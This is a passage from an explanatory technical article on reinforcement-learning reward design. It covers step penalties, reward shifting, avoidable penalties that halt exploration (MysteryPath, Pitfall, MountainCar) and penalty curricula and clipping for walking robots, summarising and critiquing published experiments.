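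The comparison depends on the size of the rewards, which Sowerby and colleagues limited to between −1 and +1. A goal reward of 20 would give the same action gap as a step cost of 1, but an agent with Q-values of zero would still search for the goal at random, because it receives no reward until it gets there. The action gap therefore can't explain why the first search takes so long. It probably matters more once the agent has found the goal and has to distinguish between actions with nearly equal values, especially if a neural network estimates those values with some error.

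Their other measure, the *subjective discount*, describes how short-sighted an agent could be and still prefer the intended policy. It is the lowest discount factor from which that policy stays optimal all the way up to the real one. For the row of squares, Sowerby and colleagues also required an action gap of at least 0.01. The subjective discount is then 0.9249 for the step penalty, because 0.9249⁵⁹ is 0.01, and 0.9238 for the combination. The goal reward has none, since its gap is too small even at the real discount factor of 0.95.

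In tests on the textbook grid from the previous section, the agent usually learned faster when the rewards had a low subjective discount. Sowerby and colleagues used this to design better rewards automatically. Their program set a penalty of 0.0223 for each step, a reward of 0.6119 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for the pit. With these values, the agent's preferred action was the intended one in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the standard rewards of −0.04, +1 and −1. However, the agent learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest possible one.

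More frequent feedback didn't always help. In one version of the 60-square row, every third square was a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, and the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. This may be because the agent loses an average of 0.85 per move by stepping back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour, but 0.9 by walking on. Walking on is better only because the penalties stop at the distant goal, so the agent has to look far ahead to see the advantage.

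Sowerby and colleagues did better with subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal, which lowered the subjective discount to 0.8232. They also gave every square its own reward. The best of these schemes had a subjective discount of 0.2128, and its intermediate rewards were all negative so that the agent would not prefer them to the goal. Another, with an action gap close to zero, led to much slower learning.

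### Moving all the rewards up or down

A neural network's Q-value estimates usually start near zero, whatever the rewards are. Sun and colleagues used this to control exploration by shifting the rewards. Adding a constant b to every reward moves the correct Q-values by b/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the network's starting estimates. With b = −0.5 and γ = 0.99, the correct values fall by 50. Starting at zero is then like starting 50 points higher with the original rewards, so the agent is optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. With b = +0.5, it is like starting 50 points lower, so the agent prefers actions it has already tried.

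Sun and colleagues tested the negative shift with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on MountainCar and four small navigation tasks. They ran each method ten times, and DQN with a shift of −0.5 did better than ordinary DQN. But in tasks that end at the goal, the shift also penalizes every step, which gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. The improvement may therefore come partly from this incentive and partly from the optimism.

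A second comparison used *random network distillation*, a method that gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. One network learns to imitate another whose outputs are fixed and random. The bonus is the size of the first network's error, which shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. DQN did worse with this bonus than without it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the bonus being positive. It starts near 1 everywhere, so at first it acts as a positive shift and makes the agent cautious. Subtracting 1 from the bonus improved learning, and subtracting 1.5 improved it further.

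This also shows how a novelty bonus differs from optimistic initialisation. An agent has to visit a new situation before it can collect the bonus, so if it always takes the best-looking action, it may never get there. A negative shift lowers the value of actions the agent has already tried, so untried actions look better by comparison.

For simulated walking robots, Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each update of the policy. This beat TD3, the algorithm it was based on, in all five tasks. In most of them it also beat every alternative they tried, including one with three networks and no shifts, so the extra networks alone don't explain the gain there.

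When an agent learns only from recordings, shifting rewards in the opposite direction works better. Such *offline* learners can't try an action to check a high estimate, so optimism about unfamiliar actions does lasting damage. Sun and colleagues added shifts to two offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, both already designed to keep the agent from relying on actions that are rare in the data. A positive shift improved performance in all the experiments, and a negative one made it worse.

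One of these tasks was Hopper, the one-legged robot that Kostrikov and colleagues also used. A positive shift rewards the robot for staying upright, as their constant reward did. The shift may have helped partly for that reason, not only because it made the estimates more conservative.

### Robots that lose a point at every step

A constant penalty per step can also compete with rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three reward schemes for a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. The guiding reward subtracted the distance to the target at every step and gave +1 inside it. The contact reward gave +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. In the third scheme, which they call a minimum-time task, the arm received −1 per step, and the episode ended once it had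 reached the target and almost stopped moving.

Thirty agents were trained on each version with SAC, an algorithm that learns Q-values and a randomised policy together. Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, slower with the contact reward, and slowest and least regular with the step cost. After training, however, the step-cost agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easier task, which had a larger target, and about twice as fast in the harder one. They also stayed inside the target longer. In the harder task they even scored better on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it.

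The slow learning is consistent with Koenig and Simmons's results, because they compared the step penalty with a reward given only on arrival. Here, the guiding reward indicates at every step whether the arm is getting closer, and the arm receives the contact reward repeatedly while it stays inside the target. A step penalty provides neither kind of information. Its advantage here is that it measures arrival time, which is exactly what the designer wants to minimize.

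The arm still has to find the target, and a neural network doesn't keep a separate estimate for each position, as the agent did for each square in the five-square row. When the network lowers its estimate for one position, it also lowers its estimates for similar positions that the arm has never visited. Vasan and colleagues found that the best early sign of success was how often the untrained agent hit the goal by moving randomly.

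How often random movement reaches the goal depends on the time limit after which the agent starts again from a new position. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the goal, but it can also leave it stuck in an unhelpful position for longer. With Franka, a real robot arm that had to bring its camera close to a bean bag, random movement reached the goal 13 times in 20,000 steps with a six-second limit and about eight times with a thirty-second limit. Vasan and colleagues recommend adjusting the time limit, and before training they aimed for random movement to reach the goal at least ten times in 20,000 steps.

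Two real robot arms and two real wheeled robots met this target, learning from camera images with no reward except −1 per step. Each learned its task in 60,000 to 160,000 steps, or about one to four and a half hours of robot experience, not counting the time for resets and charging. On the two arms, the final policies were only slightly faster than those trained with a guiding reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

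### A deeper valley for MountainCar

Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, compared a reward at the goal with a penalty for every step as part of a study of random resetting. They returned agents to the start at random times during training to see whether this cut short long, unproductive wandering. One of their tasks was based on MountainCar, in which the car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. They made the task harder by extending the valley on the side away from the goal, where the car could get lost.

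A moderate rate of interruptions helped the DQN agents find the goal more often and learn faster when the reward was +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. When the reward was −1 per step, the learning curves for different interruption rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates were slightly harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle once each step carried a penalty. In the standard, shallower valley, interruptions didn't help with either reward scheme, because the car found the goal reliably without them.

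This is good evidence that the step penalty removed a particular difficulty, since each condition had 2,048 training runs. It doesn't show how much faster the step penalty is overall, because Zhou and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each scheme and chose a learning rate forty times higher for the step penalty.

A step penalty isn't always enough, either. Parker and Sheppard (2025), in *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, built a small walled grid with a penalty of 1 per step and two exits. The exit near the start gave a reward of 7, and the one in the far corner, reachable only through a gap in the wall, gave 14. Ordinary Q-learning started with value estimates of zero and took a random action half the time at first, then less and less often. Its average return was still negative at the end of training. A variant that favoured actions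 with better results than expected when exploring came close to the best possible score.

Koenig's guarantee doesn't apply to this experiment. Parker and Sheppard's learner moved its value estimates only a tenth of the way to their targets with each update, made many random moves, and had to start again after 21 steps, which left little time to search the far side of the wall. Parker and Sheppard also report that DQN learned almost nothing in 400 episodes of MountainCar, where every step carries a penalty of 1. Zhou and colleagues trained their agents for 150,000 steps with carefully tuned settings, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The benefit of a step penalty seems to depend a good deal on the rest of the training set-up.

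### When a baseline cancels the penalty

All these agents learn Q-values, so the value of an action they have tried can fall below that of one they haven't. A policy-gradient agent has no separate estimate for each untried action. It compares the return from the actions it took with a baseline, and a uniform penalty lowers both.

Suppose an agent has 100 moves per episode, rewards are not discounted, and the agent has never found the goal. With a goal reward, the returns and the baseline are all 0, so the advantage is zero. With a penalty of 1 per step, every return is −100, and the advantage is also zero once the baseline reaches −100. In both cases the updates don't favour any action, and the agent has to find the goal through the randomness of its actions. The step penalty can have an effect at the beginning, while the baseline is still near zero, because every action then has a negative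 advantage and the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did. This resembles optimistic initialisation, but it ends once the baseline reaches −100.

The schemes start to differ when some episodes reach the goal. With a baseline of −100, an agent that arrives after 60 moves has a return of −60 and an advantage of +40, while one that arrives after 90 moves has an advantage of only +10. An undiscounted goal reward would be 1 in both cases. For this kind of learner, a step penalty is therefore mainly useful for shortening a route the agent has already found.

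If all episodes have the same length, even this difference disappears, and shifting every reward by the same amount can affect learning only because the agent has to estimate a new baseline. Bates and colleagues measured this added difficulty in their cyber-defence agents.

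## A hidden path and a small avoidable penalty: how exploration stops

A penalty for every step can speed up a search because the agent incurs it whatever it does, but a penalty that the agent can avoid by not searching can slow the search down. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports an example of the second effect in MysteryPath, a small grid game with an invisible path.

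The agent can see its own position and the goal, but not the path between the start and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same for the whole episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes in the next episode. A good player therefore tests one square at a time, remembers which squares were safe, and retraces them after each fall.

Malegaonkar and colleagues trained PPO agents with six kinds of neural network. Five have a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and the sixth uses only the current screen. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. In another version of the game, each step off the path also carried a penalty of 1/128, or about 0.008. Even an agent that fell on every step of an episode would lose only 1 in total.

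The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in tests near the end of training. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 20 million steps. E3B and NovelD are exploration bonuses. In the last column, a tiny reward for returning to squares the agent had already visited replaces the penalty.

| Network | Goal reward only | With penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD | Reward for revisiting |
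|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every network failed completely. During the last 80% of training, the agents kept moving but stayed where they could not fall. The median number of falls per episode was zero, and episodes ran to the full 128 steps.

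Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. This is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent that has to find the path must risk some falls, so its best possible return is slightly lower, and near the end of an episode it may do better to stop testing squares. Never searching is still far from optimal, as the agents with bonuses showed.

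### Why a new agent gives up

Suppose a new agent falls 20 times in an episode. The falls reduce its return by 20/128, or about 0.16. Staying on safe squares gives a return of exactly 0, so trying for the goal is better only if the agent reaches it with a probability of more than about 0.16. Discounting raises this threshold somewhat, because the goal comes after the falls. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty loses about 0.11 per episode on average by trying, and training makes it less likely to try again.

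An agent that has learned to search gains more reward from reaching the goal than it loses by falling. In the runs for which Malegaonkar and colleagues counted falls, GatedDeltaNet agents trained with the penalty and E3B fell 7 times per episode and reached the goal 63% of the time. Before discounting, their net reward was 0.63 − 0.05, or about 0.58 per episode. Even the GRU agents, which fell 14 times and succeeded 22% of the time, had a net reward of 0.11. The penalty is small compared with the reward a competent agent gets, but a new agent loses reward by searching until it gets better at finding the goal.

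Once the agent stops falling, nothing restarts its search. Every episode returns 0, as the agent expects, so the updates favour no action. Malegaonkar and colleagues saw the error in the agents' value estimates shrink almost to nothing, which would normally be a good sign.

Tracking *entropy*, another common check, would not have revealed the problem either. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are, and a sharp drop is often a sign that an agent has settled on one behaviour too early. Here it stayed high because the agents chose quite randomly among moves that carried no penalty. Training also included a small reward for entropy, which an agent could collect without leaving the safe squares.

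This kind of failure can also happen without a penalty, as it did in the version that rewarded agents for revisiting squares. Each return to a known square earned about 0.0008, so an agent could collect at most 0.1 in an episode, a tenth of the reward for the goal. Success still fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 in the networks with memory. In both versions, a new agent can do better with a safe routine than by searching, either because searching is penalised or because the routine is rewarded.

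Which behaviour earns a reward matters more than how often the agent receives one. In a further version, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. With this reward and no bonus for exploring, RetNet reached the goal 75% of the time and GatedDeltaNet 67%.

### When waiting is free

The squares where the agents stayed are *zero-cost states*, where an agent can remain without penalty. This explains why the penalty in MysteryPath stopped the search, while the uniform step penalties in the previous section helped it. If every step in MysteryPath carried a penalty of 1/128, an agent that stayed put would lose 1 over a full episode. An agent that searched could not lose more than that and would lose less whenever it reached the goal early, so even a 1% chance of success would make searching the better choice.

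Suppose a Q-learning agent's estimates start at zero. A uniform penalty lowers its estimate for waiting as well as for testing a square. If only falls are penalised, one fall pushes the estimate for testing a square below zero while the estimate for waiting stays at zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate then waits from that point on. A PPO agent would gain less from a uniform penalty, because its baseline cancels the penalty, but the penalty wouldn't discourage it from testing squares either.

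Two versions of MountainCar show the same contrast. In the usual version, the car loses 1 at every step whether or not it uses its engine. In the continuous version, which *GEP-PG* (2018) describes, the agent chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1, loses 0.1 × a² at each step, and earns 100 at the top of the hill. Driving at full power for 100 steps brings a total penalty of only 10, so climbing the hill is clearly worthwhile. But until the car has reached the top once, the agent learns from the rewards only that using the engine brings a penalty, which it can avoid by standing still. According to *GEP-PG*, an agent that learns by gradual updates has to reach the goal soon enough for the reward to overcome its tendency to stop accelerating.

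Agents get stuck this way in practice. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the policy ended up either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley. In *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), the comparison agents stayed stuck if they missed the goal in the first several episodes, even with more random actions or a reward for entropy. This may be because random pushes mostly cancel out, whereas the car needs a long series of well-timed pushes to build speed.

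A penalty-free state doesn't always stop exploration, however. Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a similar experiment in MiniGrid-MemoryS13, where the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor, and choose the matching object at a junction. Each move carried a penalty of 1/845, where 845 was the maximum number of steps. Three of the five networks with memory chose correctly about half the time, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, the success rates of the other two fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.86 to 0.79, which is well within the variation between runs.

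Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the absence of a collapse to the absence of a comparable zero-penalty state, but their own description of the environment contradicts this, because it includes an action called "done" that carries no penalty. A more likely explanation is that guessing has a positive expected return. An agent that has never looked at the first object still chooses correctly half the time. If it takes 100 moves to reach the junction, the guess is worth 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 before discounting, and waiting would be the better choice only if the agent needed more than 420 moves. In MysteryPath, by contrast, a new agent rarely reaches the goal by luck. A penalty therefore seems to stop exploration when the agent can avoid it by doing nothing useful and the agent's first attempts lose more than they gain.

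In MemoryS13, the success rate of the agent without memory was higher with the penalty (0.50) than without it (0.35), because three of its ten runs without the penalty scored zero. Since nearly every action was penalised, the penalty may have worked like an ordinary penalty on every step and encouraged the agent to finish.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March described the general mechanism in a 2001 study of how people and organisations learn from experience. They called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a stove lid, hot or cold.

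Suppose one option gains 3 half the time and loses 1 half the time, while the alternative always gives 0. The first option is worth 1 on average, so a learner should keep choosing it. But half of all learners will lose 1 on their first try, and if they then always choose the option with the better average so far, they will never try it again. A learner that gains 3 on its first try overestimates the option, but it keeps choosing it and gradually learns the true average. Learners therefore correct estimates that are too high but leave many that are too low.

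MysteryPath is slightly different, because a new agent's searches do lose reward at first. The agent correctly learns this, but it never learns that searching would gain reward once its searches improved. The wolf that ran into a rock had a similar problem, since it could not get better at catching sheep without chasing them.

*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a closer match to the hot stove. A simulated five-fingered robot hand was trained to press a fragile block with a force of more than 5 newtons. Success earned a reward of 5, but if the force on the block rose by more than 3 newtons at once, the block broke, which brought a penalty of 0.5 and ended the episode. If every contact ended in one of these two ways, touching the block would give a positive average reward as long as more than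 one contact in eleven succeeded. Agents trained with only these rewards broke the block a few times and then avoided touching it, even though pressing gently would have worked.

New experience doesn't always correct the mistake. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, studied a task with no penalties, where one small step left earns the reward. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates the value of actions and another, the actor, chooses them. In about 1% of 10,000 runs, the actor ended up always going right, even though random moves kept finding the reward.

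The runs failed because of how DDPG updates the actor, adjusting its choice in whichever direction the estimated value rises. In these runs, a slightly smaller step to the right was estimated to be exactly as worthless as a full one, so the actor's choice didn't change. Even when Matheron and colleagues let a perfect policy collect the experience from step 20,000 onwards, the stuck agents didn't recover. Every run that found the reward within its first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600. An avoidable penalty may therefore do lasting damage to this kind of learner simply by delaying its first success.

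### Paying the agent to explore

Both bonuses in MysteryPath reward the agent for seeing something new. E3B gives a bonus at every step, and a larger one when the current screen differs from those the agent has seen in the same episode. In a grid, this works roughly like counting visits to each square. NovelD gives a bonus only the first time the agent sees a screen in an episode, and only if that screen is less familiar than the previous one. It measures familiarity over all of training, using random network distillation.

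With either bonus, success recovered to within 0.06 of what the same bonus achieved without the penalty. But the bonuses could not replace memory. The GRU and LSTM agents, which seem to remember less of the path, stayed below 0.20, and the agent without memory stayed close to zero because it could not use what it discovered.

E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for a fall and NovelD's only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with both. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses did not work by outweighing the penalty. But the comparison is misleading, because the agent receives the average bonus at every step and the penalty only when it falls. NovelD's average of 0.0023 per step adds up to 0.29 over a full episode, while the 6.7 falls of a GatedDeltaNet agent subtract 0.05. An agent that stays on a few squares collects hardly any of this bonus,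 so exploring may have become the more rewarding choice.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also report that under the penalty, no agent without a bonus ever reached the goal, while agents with one first reached it within 10,000 steps. They take this as evidence that the agents without a bonus never saw the reward. But PPO collected 8,192 steps of experience before its first update, and 11 of the 12 first successes they list came before then, when the bonus could not yet have changed the agent's behaviour. Untrained agents evidently reach the goal by chance now and then, so it would be odd if this never happened in the runs without a bonus. Those agents probably did reach the goal a few times early on, but not often enough to outweigh their many falls.

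A bonus can also lower the success rate. When the agents already earned a reward for progress along the path, E3B reduced RetNet's success rate from 0.75 to 0.61. With only the goal reward, making the bonus about three times larger reduced the success rate to zero in both networks tested, although this was a short check with one run per network.

The robot hand shows that it also matters what the bonus is for. In another task, Huang and colleagues used a block that could not break and gave a reward of 1 for pressing it with more than 5 newtons. They then added a penalty for sudden increases in force. If the force on a finger rises by m newtons in one step, the penalty is

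m / (1 + e^(4 − 2m)).

A sudden jump from 0 to 5 newtons incurs a penalty of almost 5, far more than the reward of 1. Increasing the force by half a newton at a time incurs a total penalty of only about 0.24. Gentle pressing therefore earns a net reward, but a hand that moves at random mostly makes sudden, heavily penalised contact. With only the task reward and this penalty, the agents learned not to touch anything.

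Huang and colleagues first tried to restore exploration with a reward for surprise, given when the agent wrongly predicted the hand's next position, speed and sense of touch. The hand moved into interesting poses but seldom touched the block, since movements in the air could be just as surprising. A general bonus for novelty was enough in MysteryPath, probably because the agent had to leave the safe squares to see anything new.

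They then rewarded the agent for wrong predictions of the penalty itself. The agent could earn this reward only by touching something, and hard impacts earned almost none. With this curiosity reward, the agents learned to press the block gently, and did so as quickly as agents trained without any penalty. This curiosity reward also worked best on the fragile block and on a real robot hand, although the tests on the real hand had only three runs per method.

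Shaping is an alternative to curiosity when the designer knows what progress looks like. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* extends potential-based shaping to actions as well as states. With one form of its advice, the car reached the goal in every trial of the continuous MountainCar task.

### Pitfall and the clipped rewards

Agents had stopped exploring in the Atari game Pitfall long before MysteryPath. The player runs through 255 rooms containing only 32 treasures, each worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, and many actions along the way bring a penalty of a few points or as little as one. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. It warns that a rescue robot told to find survivors and avoid damage to itself could fail in the same way, because at first exploring is much more likely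 to damage the robot than to find anyone.

A standard adjustment to rewards made Pitfall harder still. Because scores vary widely between Atari games, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that the same settings could be used for seven games. The paper warned that an agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later systems used a similar rule, limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that this makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 identical to the agent.

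A treasure worth 2,000 points makes up for 2,000 one-point penalties in the real game, but for only one after clipping. Clipping therefore changes which policy is best, because an agent that loses a point ten times on the way to a treasure is now better off staying at the start. Unlike in MysteryPath, this is true even for a skilled player.

Clipping was only part of the problem. Pop-Art, which rescales rewards automatically instead of clipping them, still scored −3 in the results that Ecoffet and colleagues collected. The original DQN scored −286, and Rainbow, a much improved version, scored 0, probably because it had learned to avoid the penalties. Random network distillation, which did well in another hard Atari game, also scored −3. By early 2019, no learning agent had scored above zero in a test with some randomness unless it had learned from human demonstrations.

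Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore method separates exploration from reward. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to one of them, and takes random actions from there. It is more likely to pick places that it has chosen less often or that have unexplored neighbours, and it uses the score only to decide which of several routes to the same place to keep. Losing a few points therefore doesn't stop it from entering a new room. When it identified places by a blurred image of the screen, it found 22 rooms and no treasure. It visited all 255 rooms when it used the player's position and the room number, and found routes that scored about 70,000 points on average.

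These routes were fixed sequences of actions that worked only if the game ran exactly as before, so Ecoffet and colleagues used PPO to train a network that could cope with random variation. The network started near the end of a successful route and gradually had to play more of it. Even with this help, clipping the rewards made learning nearly impossible, so they multiplied every reward by 0.001 instead, which kept the reward for a treasure thousands of times larger than a small penalty.

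The penalties also interfered with a rule meant to save time by stopping any attempt whose score fell below the example route's score from 50 steps earlier. An attempt that lost a single point could break this rule even if the example lost the same point at the same place, because the comparison used the example's score from before the loss. Ecoffet and colleagues had to let attempts fall up to 250 points behind.

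The finished agents averaged 59,494 points, compared with 47,821 for a human expert. The best attempt scored 107,363 out of a possible 112,000. Go-Explore had advantages that most earlier agents lacked, including the information about rooms and the ability to return to any saved moment of the game while exploring.

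## Walking robots: penalties that teach standing still

A legged robot can avoid many penalties by standing still. Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation and then copy the finished policy to the real machine. The robot is rewarded for matching a commanded speed, but most of the other terms in its reward are penalties, such as those for large motor torques, jerky motion, slipping feet and collisions. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trained up to 50 simulated robots with two rewards for following the command, two small bonuses for staying in the episode, and 19 penalties.

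Without the penalties, a robot can match the commanded speed in ways that would damage a real machine. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) describes a small four-legged robot trained on the speed reward alone. It followed the command very well but did badly on the penalty terms. With all the penalties in place, the robot could learn to ignore the speed reward and stand still, which satisfies several penalty terms at once. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difficulty with ANYmal, a robot the size of a dog. Low penalties on joint torque and joint speed led to unnatural motion, and high ones led to standing still.

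### Why the first clumsy steps don't pay

Suppose the command is 1 m/s and the robot earns a tracking reward of

exp(−e² / 0.25)

at each step, where e is the difference between its speed and the command. Bohlinger and Peters use a reward of this form. A perfect match earns 1, and standing still earns 0.018. A clumsy gait at 0.3 m/s earns 0.141, but if its jerks and slips bring penalties of 0.2, the total is −0.059. The robot therefore does better by standing.

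A practised gait at 0.9 m/s would earn 0.961, or 0.761 after the same penalties, so standing is far from the best policy. It is a *local optimum*, meaning small changes to the behaviour lower the total even though a large change would raise it. Learning algorithms mostly make small changes, so they can get stuck there.

The tracking reward favours walking, unlike the reward in MysteryPath, which gave the agent no information until it reached the goal. But the reward follows a bell-shaped curve that is nearly flat when the robot is standing still. Going from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds only 0.021, while the same increase around half the commanded speed adds about 0.15. The robot therefore gets the least reward for improving early in training, when its movements are clumsiest.

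A wider curve would help. Aractingi and colleagues use exp(−e²), multiplied by a constant. Without the constant, standing earns 0.368 and the clumsy gait earns 0.613, or 0.413 after penalties, so walking still earns more. But the robot gains less from matching the target speed precisely, because it already earns 0.990 at 0.9 m/s. Widening the curve also isn't always enough, since Aractingi and colleagues saw robots stand still even with this one.

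These robots also start training near the local optimum of standing still, because in both projects the network chooses target angles for the joints. Hwangbo and colleagues note that such a policy starts out standing. They consider this an advantage, because a network that sets the motor torques directly falls over a lot at first.

### Raising the penalties gradually

If the penalties in the example are a tenth as large, the clumsy gait earns 0.141 − 0.02 = 0.121, which is more than standing still earns. Keeping the penalties that low would bring back the unnatural motion, so many designers start with small penalties and increase them during training. This gradual increase in difficulty is called a *curriculum*.

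Hwangbo and colleagues multiply every penalty, except the ones for missing the target speed, by a factor k. The factor starts at 0.3, and after each update they replace it with k^0.997. It reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. In the example, the clumsy gait beats standing as long as k is below 0.61, which gives the robot about 300 updates to find a better gait. Once it can walk at 0.9 m/s, walking beats standing even under the full penalties. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest choosing the starting value by watching whether the robot stands still during the first hundred updates.

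ANYmal went on to run at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record. This doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed, because the robot also depended on other improvements. For example, when Hwangbo and colleagues used the same training procedure with simpler motor models, the robot couldn't take a step without falling.

Aractingi and colleagues did test the curriculum on Solo12. Their total reward is

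r = r_vel − k · r_pen,

where r_vel is the tracking reward, r_pen is the sum of the penalties, and k rises slowly from 0 to 1. They trained three robots with the curriculum and three without. The ones without it learned more slowly, differed more from each other and ended with a lower average reward. They kept their penalties low but followed the speed command poorly, as one would expect if the penalties had discouraged them from moving.

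Another version kept the gradual penalties but put the robots on rough ground from the start. These robots also incurred low penalties and tracked poorly. Rough ground probably makes the first steps clumsier, so standing still may stay attractive for longer.

In a separate experiment, Aractingi and colleagues varied the penalty for using power. They tested the finished policies in simulation with a command of 1.5 m/s:

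| Weight of power penalty | Power (W) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

As the weight increased, the robots gradually lost accuracy and used less power, rather than suddenly stopping at a critical weight. A weight of 4 reduced power use by 42% and added 0.066 m/s to the error. Aractingi and colleagues write that training fails above a weight of 10, which is hard to reconcile with their result for a weight of 20.

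Some newer systems tie the penalties to the robot's progress instead of a fixed schedule. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained ANYmal to put its feet on chosen spots. The penalties for wrong footsteps start at zero and grow with the difficulty level. The robot moves up a level when it completes at least ten stages of its footstep plan in an episode, and down a level when it completes fewer than five. So if heavier penalties make it stop stepping, they become lighter again. The episode also ends if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, so it can't stand still indefinitely to collect the bonus it earns for each time step it stays in the episode.

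*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a heavy penalty for inefficiency prevents the robot from learning the task and a light one has no effect. It applies a two-stage curriculum to several simulated robots, including ones that handle objects. As the weight of the penalties rises, the weight of the task reward falls, which keeps the overall size of the reward stable.

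### Setting negative totals to zero

Penalties can also teach a robot to fall. If the total reward for every step is negative, a robot that falls early loses less than one that stays up, just as the agent in the grid world could escape the step penalty by jumping into the pit. The legged_gym code has a setting that prevents this by replacing any negative total with zero. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues released the code in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The *legged robot config* in LeggedGym-Ex, a later offshoot of the code, has the same setting on by default.

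Clipping negative totals to zero doesn't stop a robot from standing still. In the example, it raises the clumsy gait's total from −0.059 to 0, but standing still earns 0.018. Clipping also removes the difference between totals such as −0.1 and −5, so a robot whose total is far below zero gains nothing by moving a little more smoothly.

Clipping can even favour an uneven gait, because it applies to each step separately. If a robot earns 0.3 on half its steps and loses 0.418 on the other half, its average is −0.059 without clipping and 0.15 with it. The robot can then earn more by concentrating its jerky movements in steps whose total is already negative.

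Bohlinger and Peters combine clipping with a curriculum. With the weights left out, their reward is

r = max(tracking + c · (bonus − penalties), 0) + c · bonus.

The factor c starts at zero and rises as the robot improves. It also controls how much the robots' bodies vary, so the penalties and the difficulty of the task increase together. The last bonus is outside the clipped part, probably so that a robot earns more by staying up than by falling even when the rest of the reward is zero.

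### Making a penalty proportional to the reward

In *Walk These Ways* (2022), Gabriel Margolis and Pulkit Agrawal multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow, instead of subtracting the penalties. If the factor is e^(−p), where p is the sum of the penalties, the clumsy gait in the example earns 0.141 × e^(−0.2) = 0.115, well above the reward for standing still.

The total can't go below zero, so the robot gains nothing by falling early either. Unlike clipping, multiplication still gives the robot some reason to reduce its penalties whenever it earns any task reward. It also works rather like a self-adjusting curriculum. Penalties of 0.2 take away only 0.026 from the clumsy gait but 0.174 from the gait at 0.9 m/s, because the better gait earns a larger task reward for the factor to reduce. But very large penalties push the factor close to zero, where small improvements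 hardly change the reward.

*CaT* (2024) replaces penalties with constraints, such as limits the robot should not exceed. A violation reduces all the rewards the robot can still earn, as though the episode might end there, and larger violations reduce them more. If a robot would otherwise earn 10 in future rewards, a 10% reduction removes 1, but for a robot early in training that would earn only 0.5, it removes 0.05. The method depends on future rewards being positive, because a robot facing mostly penalties would benefit from a violation that reduced them.

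### Paying only for arrival

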